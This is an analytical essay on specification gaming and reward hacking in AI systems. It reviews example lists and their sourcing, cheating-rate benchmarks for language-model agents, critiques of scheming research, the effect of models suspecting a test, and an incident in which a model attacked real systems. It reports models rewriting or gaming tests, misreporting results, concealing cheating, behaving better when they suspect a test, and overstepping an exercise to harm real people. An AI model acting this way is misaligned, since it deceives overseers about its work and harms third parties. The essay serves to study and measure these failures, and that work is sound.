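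Evidence from current language models is also mixed. Rogero cites three comparisons. In two, more capable models generally hacked their rewards more often, except for OpenAI's GPT models in one and Anthropic's Claude models in the other. In the third, more capable models did so less often. He is more confident that the hacks have become more sophisticated. Better optimization is therefore dangerous when exploiting a loophole earns the highest score, but it doesn't make every badly specified system worse.

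Branwen's other reason is that no amount of data can fix a wrong objective. This is true of the boat, because more races would not have changed what earned points. But developers increasingly train a second model on examples or human judgments to supply the reward, and that model can make the same mistake as the tank network in the story, learning a feature that only happened to accompany the right answer in its training data.

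In one of Krakovna's entries, researchers wanted a robot arm to push an object onto a marker. They trained a classifier on pictures of success and failure, then rewarded the arm according to the classifier's estimated probability of success. The arm found a peculiar position, unlike any failure in the training pictures, where the estimate was 1.0 even though the object was not on the marker.

This is a small working version of Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces. A classifier learned a slightly wrong concept from too few kinds of example, and a system searching for whatever the classifier accepted exploited the error. The case combines the mislearned concept in the tank story with the boat's exploitation of a flawed objective. When a learned concept is used as a reward, any error in the concept becomes an error in the objective, so Branwen's two kinds of failure are no longer separate.

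More data would help with the robot arm. The researchers could photograph the peculiar position, label it a failure and retrain the classifier, but they might have to repeat this many times because the arm might then find another position. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling, and also suggested learning from human players or from many similar games. It warned that these methods could fail too. For example, an agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly treat leaving the road as a minor fault in every game.

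Branwen also claims that badly chosen objectives are far more common than serious dataset bias, because people think about where their data comes from but rarely about the consequences of a wrong answer. This may be true, but Branwen gives no count of either.

### What the entries rest on

Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, is mostly well sourced, as a list meant to replace an unsourced story should be. Its 62 entries divide roughly as follows, based on the link each one gives for its original source.

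| Original source | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A paper | about 40 | A robot arm that flipped a block instead of stacking it |
| A post, talk, video or bug report from the people who built the system | about 17 | The boat |
| Journalism, a tweet or a forum comment | 5 | A vacuum cleaner that drove backward |

Nearly half the entries also link to a video or picture of the behavior. Nobody has ever produced a source from the first two rows for the tank story.

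The vacuum cleaner is the weakest case. Someone using the name Custard Smingleigh wrote on Twitter about connecting a neural network to a Roomba, with a reward for speed and a penalty for hitting the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backward, because it has no bumpers on the back. The claim is first-hand, but it came with no video, code or real name. The list credits a Tumblr blog for passing it on. The later copy omits this entry but keeps a comment from the forum Hacker News about a classifier that guessed labels from where files sat on a hard drive.

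Branwen's list is less strict. It includes a story, credited only to the username iand675, about a planner for a NASA Mars mission that had to make food, water and electricity last for as many person-days as possible. Its best plan was to kill two thirds of the crew and keep the survivor alive. There is reason to doubt the story, because killing people would not by itself raise the total. Supplies for 300 person-days would keep three people alive for 100 days or one person for 300. The plan would help only if there were some other factor, such as equipment that could produce enough for one person indefinitely but not for three. The story may leave out such a detail, or somebody may have made it up because it sounds like what a heartless optimizer would do.

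The same list includes three anecdotes from Irpan, who says they are second-hand and he has seen no video of them. In one, an agent learned to end its run early by leaving the room, because it would probably have lost points over a long run. Neither these anecdotes nor the Mars plan appears in either copy of Krakovna's list.

The paper linked in an entry does not always show where the story came from. The entry on a soccer robot that vibrated against the ball to collect rewards for touching it cites a 1999 paper in which Andrew Ng and colleagues described the experience of two other researchers, David Andre and Astro Teller. The entry on digital organisms that played dead cites a 2001 paper about evolution at high mutation rates, but credits Lehman and colleagues for the story.

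Fourteen of the 62 entries rely at least partly on the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Twelve of these also cite an earlier publication, and the other two cite only the collection. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for first-hand accounts and describe the result as fact-checked. People can therefore question the witnesses to these stories, which was never possible with the tank story. The witnesses may still misremember incidents that nobody wrote down at the time.

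The summaries in the lists are less reliable than the sources behind them. In both copies, the Road Runner agent killed itself to avoid losing, but the researchers wrote that it did so to earn more points. *Goal Misgeneralisation* also describes creatures in a game about evolution that ate their own young, a behavior that comes from a different simulation. The game's programmer had reported creatures that gained energy by suffocating themselves. Shah and Krakovna's workbook cites a 2018 bug report for the block-flipping arm, but according to the list, that report is about another arm, which moved a table instead of the block on it.

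One of these changes removed a caveat, much as Hubert Dreyfus dropped the word "legend" from the tank story. The earlier copy says that an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge exploited a flaw to make a key reappear, but notes that this may be an intentional feature of the game. The later copy includes the flaw without the caveat. Unlike the tank story, the Montezuma entry links to a video that doubtful readers can watch.

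### Why the lists can't show how often this happens

Like the tank story, Krakovna's list is limited because it includes only failures and doesn't count the systems that behaved as intended.

The list's growth over time is also a poor guide to how often systems game their objectives. It gained about 30 entries in its first two years and then only about nine more by 2023. If new entries reflected the frequency of the problem, it would have shrunk by about four fifths while far more people were training such systems. More likely, people stopped submitting cases once the phenomenon was familiar.

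The selection also favors failures that are funny and easy to see. Most entries come from games and simulations, where anyone watching can see a boat going in circles. A system that gamed its objective in a way that looked like success would be less likely to be listed.

The list can show how widely the fault occurs. Its cases involve evolution, reinforcement learning, planning, image generation and language models, so no single algorithm is to blame. Dozens of research groups failed to foresee loopholes that look obvious once someone has pointed them out, which weakens the objection that the designers in any one case should have closed theirs. Branwen attributes these failures to common sense, because people find it hard to imagine a solution they would never consider.

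These cases give only limited support to the arguments about powerful AI. A reader of Krakovna's announcement objected that words like "gaming" and "hack" suggest a system that knows what its user wants and decides to ignore it, whereas the boat had no concept of a race. Rogero writes that simple systems came upon such behavior "more or less by accident" and that training then reinforced it because it scored well. Some recent language models, by contrast, write out plans to fool the program that grades them. The older cases show that a flawed objective can produce unwanted behavior without any intent to deceive, but they provide no evidence about what a system would do if it understood that its behavior was unwanted.

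Gaming can even be a good sign for people developing algorithms because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, exploiting a loophole shows that an agent can find new solutions. The same ability led the Go program AlphaGo to a famous move that surprised human experts and helped it beat Lee Sedol. They know of no objective way to separate brilliant solutions from perverse ones, other than by whether the designer is pleased.

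### Did risk writers change their examples?

Documented cases did replace the tank story in AI risk writing, though more slowly and less completely than the lists might suggest. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter illustrated technical failure with the tank legend and an imaginary galaxy of smiley faces. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and five colleagues, set out the problem of reward hacking for machine learning researchers. Its main example was also imaginary, an office-cleaning robot that might switch off its own vision to avoid seeing any mess, but it also mentioned a real case, the evolved radio.

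OpenAI published the boat example that December, six months after the paper, and referred readers to the paper for a longer discussion. The example therefore illustrated a worry already in print, rather than being the original reason for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book relies heavily on a comparison with natural selection that is not on any of these lists. Natural selection favored ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and it produced people who enjoy sweeteners with no calories. Unlike the tank story, the biology is well established, but people dispute whether AI training resembles evolution closely enough for the comparison to hold.

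The change is clearest in a report by Rogero, published in September 2026 by MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky wrote about tanks in 2006. Rogero begins with three cases from Krakovna and colleagues' post: the boat, the robot hand and a simulated walker that slid along the ground by exploiting a bug. He then adds newer cases from outside the lists. In one, OpenAI had trained some models with a reward meant to give them a "Nerdy" personality. Answers that mentioned goblins happened to score higher, so the models began to mention goblins. OpenAI then used some of their answers to train later models, which strengthened the habit.

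In a much more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and of several other victims, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been assigned.

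## Tests that measure how often models game their tasks

Krakovna's list cannot show how often models game their tasks. Measuring that rate requires a known number of attempts and a rule for what counts as gaming. To learn what causes the behavior, researchers also need a comparison, such as the same task with a different instruction. Since 2025, several groups have run such tests on language models that work as agents, mostly on programming and computer security tasks. These groups often call the behavior cheating, which here means getting or seeking a good score in a way the user did not intend, whatever the model's motives.

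### METR's count

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on OpenAI's o3 model and two collections of tasks. On HCAST, which consists mostly of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, which consists of AI research problems, it cheated more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate of at least 30%. It cheated in every run of one RE-Bench task.

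METR suggests that RE-Bench made cheating easier because the model could see the whole scoring program, though the tasks were also harder. Either way, a single figure for how often o3 cheats would depend mostly on which tasks were chosen.

The count also depends on how well people detect cheating. On RE-Bench, METR's staff looked for suspiciously high scores and then read those runs. HCAST scores have a ceiling, so for HCAST they had another language model flag suspicious runs for people to review. When they tried both methods on an older model's RE-Bench runs, both found two cases, the flagging model alone found two more, and the search for high scores alone found one more.

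The overlap between the two methods' findings gives an estimate of how many cases both missed, just as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. One method found four cases and the other found three, with two cases in both sets, so together they found five. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the estimated total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, which means both missed about one. This estimate rests on very few cases, and it would be too low if both methods tend to miss the same subtle ones. METR says its counts may be significant underestimates.

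Some runs are hard to classify even after someone has read them. In one task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers from a place where it wrongly assumed they were stored. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking although there were no answers to read, and a stricter definition would have given a lower rate.

After o3 produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. So o3, unlike the boat in CoastRunners, could sometimes identify its own cheating. On other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user intended.

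METR tried four additions to the instructions for one task, with 20 runs each. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It still planned to cheat in most runs, so it was not cheating merely because nobody had told it not to. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%, so these tests could easily have missed a modest effect.

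People who attempted METR's tasks could earn more by scoring higher, but METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. The comparison is imperfect because people could cheat in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.

### Tests that an honest program must fail

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) lets researchers count cheating without having to recognize it. It uses two existing collections of programming tasks, in which automatic tests check the agent's program. A language model altered the tests to contradict the written task. The agent is told to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that is wrong. A program that does what the task describes must fail the altered tests, so every pass counts as cheating.

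The researchers altered the tests in two ways. Suppose a function should return 4 when its input is 2. In the "one-off" version, the test requires 5 instead. In the "conflicting" version, one test requires 4 and another requires 5, so no ordinary program can pass both. For the larger collection, which consists of repairs to real software, the researchers ran each task's known correct solution against the altered tests and discarded the task if the solution passed.

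On the conflicting software repairs, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50% and o3 in 49%. On the one-off repairs, GPT-5 cheated more often, in 76% of tasks. This may be partly because a model could reasonably treat a single odd test as right and the written description as out of date, which it could not do in the conflicting version. On short, self-contained programming problems with one-off changes, GPT-5 cheated in only 2.9% of tasks.

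The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the short problems. With conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% under the strictest one. The loosest instruction told the model to pass all the tests, which it could do only by cheating. On the software repairs, loosening the instruction raised GPT-5's cheating rate only from 54% to 66%.

The researchers also found that much of the cheating depended on the agent being unable to stop. Their strict instruction told the agent to stop if a test was wrong, but the program running the experiment kept prompting it to try again. When they let the agent end the task by asking a person for help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

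Because every pass in ImpossibleBench is a known cheat, Zhong and colleagues could also measure how well language models detect cheating. The models detected 86–89% of cheats on the short problems but only 42–65% on the software repairs. Studies that rely on one model to detect another's cheating can therefore undercount it. If a detector catches half of all cheats and never flags an honest run, a measured rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%.

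### Rates in 2026

Later studies tested more models and found very different rates. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models once on each of 23 computer security tasks under each of three sets of instructions, and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they passed only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. Two earlier audits of work on a similar benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs.

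The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behavior and threatened automatic failure, reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, a much larger effect than METR saw with o3. Four models cheated more under anti-cheating instructions, but each model had only 23 runs per condition, so chance could explain some of these increases. The remaining cheating shifted from looking up published solutions toward probing the test's infrastructure.

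The AI safety company Gray Swan launched the newest comparison, a public tracker, on 1 December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. A Ukrainian news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), adds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1% and Grok 4.7 had 50.9%.

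Gray Swan defines reward hacking broadly enough to include crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. For example, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was using, which may be closer to carelessness than to fooling a grader.

An average over 25 scenarios can also hide very different patterns. If the scenarios count equally, a model scores 4% whether it always cheats in one scenario and never in the others, or cheats one time in 25 in every scenario. The first pattern is a specific fault that the developer might fix, while the second is a general tendency that could appear anywhere. Repeating the scenarios measures the rate of cheating in each one more precisely but does not show what the model would do in a new one.

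In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30% on another benchmark, which is still in development. Gray Swan, by contrast, had found no difference between the two models. When peralice skimmed the runs in which the grader had marked Fable as cheating, the grader at first seemed wrong, but a closer look showed that Fable had misreported the numbers its programs used.

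Asking models whether they gamed a task does not settle the question either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) caught five leading models cheating on security tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

### From gaming tests to other misbehavior

A high cheating rate matters more if models that learn to cheat also learn to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by giving a model documents that described ways to game programming tests, then training it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that could be gamed in those ways. When the model learned to game the tests, it also began to deceive and to sabotage work in separate evaluations.

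The researchers' most informative comparison changed only how the training instructions described gaming the tests. When the instructions said it was acceptable, the model still did it, but the wider misbehavior largely disappeared. The wider misbehavior therefore seems to have come from learning to do something forbidden, rather than from the exploits themselves. The experiment was partly staged, because the researchers had planted knowledge of the exploits and chosen tasks that rewarded them, so the rates it found do not apply to ordinary training.

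### The case of the talking chimps

In July 2025, twelve researchers at AISI criticized the methods of a neighboring field, research on scheming, which means the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers recorded such combinations without working out how often impressive ones would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then documented every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a 16-sign request for an orange. The field lost its funding after he published.

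Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the research on scheming. In one widely repeated anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. In a study of chess, o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept this as strong evidence. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and these may simply have been bad moves.

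Summerfield and colleagues also objected to experiments that lacked a suitable control. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. That result is as consistent with ordinary obedience as with deliberate underperformance. In others, a model given two conflicting instructions sometimes followed the more alarming one, such as avoiding shutdown. They suggest repeating such tests with a harmless conflict, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, its inconsistency about shutdown is not evidence of a drive to survive.

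They anticipate the reply that a single striking case is enough when the worst outcome would be a catastrophe. They answer that a tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or mistaken, and only repetition can show which. Another reply is that the stakes justify a lower standard of proof. They think judging evidence by how frightening its implications are leads to groupthink. They are right about the evidence, but people can still take precautions against a serious danger before the evidence is strong, as long as they do not overstate the evidence.

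They concede that the comparison with apes is flawed in one way, since AI abilities grow quickly and those of chimpanzees do not. A study with every possible control may take so long that nobody uses the models it describes anymore. They still thought in 2025 that researchers were putting too much weight on speed.

This criticism mostly does not apply to the studies of cheating rates. Zhong and colleagues compared instructions on the same tasks and used an exact rule for what counted as cheating, and Kouremetis audited every run. Research on scheming has also become less open to this criticism. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study, placed opportunities for sabotage in four codebases that developers use and systematically varied the models' goals and circumstances. Models were much more likely to scheme when they had any conflicting goal, even promoting mechanical pencils, but making the task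 urgent had little effect.

Much like the desserts, the pencils show that the behavior does not depend on a sinister story. But the researchers supplied the goals, through instructions or hints in the code, so their results show what models do with a conflicting goal, not how often ordinary training produces one.

### When a contrived test is fair evidence

Whether a contrived test is fair depends on what it is meant to show. One well-documented success is enough to show that a model can do something, however odd the setting. To show that the model tends to do it, the test must also leave it a reasonable alternative. Summerfield and colleagues note that in a well-known experiment where a model blackmailed an employee, the scenario had ruled out other ways to reach the goal. ImpossibleBench had a milder form of this problem until its researchers let the agent ask for help. The 54% and the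 9% are both correct measurements of GPT-5, but the second is a better guide to how an agent behaves when it can hand a problem back to its user.

Estimating how often a model will cheat in real use requires one more number:

rate in use = share of tasks that offer a chance to cheat × rate of cheating when there is one

ImpossibleBench measures only how often a model cheats when a task's tests are contradictory. If one real programming task in 200 had such tests, a model that cheats on 54% of them would cheat this way on 0.27% of all its tasks. The one in 200 is hypothetical, and developers would have to examine their own work to find the real share. Contrived tests are most useful for comparing models or instructions, because the unknown share is then the same for each. Even these comparisons can mislead, since the Claude models got different results on the two benchmarks.

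### When models suspect a test

The formula assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, and this assumption is becoming less safe. Anthropic's researchers inspect a model's internal activity during safety tests and have a judge score whether awareness of the test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found this in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic's published report on Mythos 5.2 gives almost no indication of how this awareness changed the model's behavior.

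peralice measured one such change by adding a line to the instructions for a single task, stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, and such an explicit announcement is unlike the subtle clues in most tests.

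Suppose a model cheats in 7% of runs when it takes the situation for a test and in 34% when it does not. If it suspects a fraction *s* of the runs, the measured rate is

7% × *s* + 34% × (1 − *s*)

If the model suspects it is being tested in half the runs, the measured cheating rate is 20.5%. If a later version suspects this in 90% of runs, the measured rate is 9.7%. The developer would see the rate fall by about half, although both versions would cheat 34% of the time in real use, where they wouldn't suspect a test.

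Test awareness can also have the opposite effect. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 35%) and affected real people and organizations.

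AISI's researchers then repeated the exercise in simulation to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. Such a model might do more harm in a test than in real use, but Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, since the original incident had real victims.

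Good behavior in a test is harder to interpret. *AutoHoney* found that models usually scheme less when they suspect a test, though with notable exceptions. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the tests that followed the incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The cause could be better training or greater awareness of the test.

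Reading a model's reasoning might help decide between such explanations, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. METR had warned in 2025 that developers could contribute to this problem. If they penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they also reward any cheating the monitor misses. METR suggested fixing the flaw in the scoring program instead.

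### What the rates imply about takeover

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings, warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Presenting alongside Geoffrey Hinton, he argued that training rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). His main example was the AISI incident, in which the model used a fake account to pressure a real software maintainer.

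The measured rates are strong evidence that models game their grading. Several groups have observed it with different tasks and in models from many companies, and METR's questions to o3 show that it can happen even when a model can tell that the user would object. It is not inevitable, though, since the rates on Gray Swan's test alone range from under 1% to over 60%.

The cheating rates provide much less support for Christiano's forecast. He is describing a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people cannot stop them, as quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026). A model that fakes a test result may have no aim beyond that task, and no benchmark of cheating measures whether a model could resist being shut down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) addresses that question more directly. After studying the most capable internal models at four companies, METR concluded that agents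 there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small group of agents running without people's knowledge. This is a judgment about what could happen, not a measured frequency, and neither it nor the cheating rates show when people might lose control of AI systems.

Low cheating rates would not necessarily reassure Christiano. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his view that models already adjust their behavior to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. He may be right, but cheating rates alone cannot test his warning if low rates don't count against it. Comparisons like peralice's could test it, because a model that rarely cheated whether or not it had reason to suspect a test would be evidence against this part of his argument. Fable 5.2 did not behave that way.
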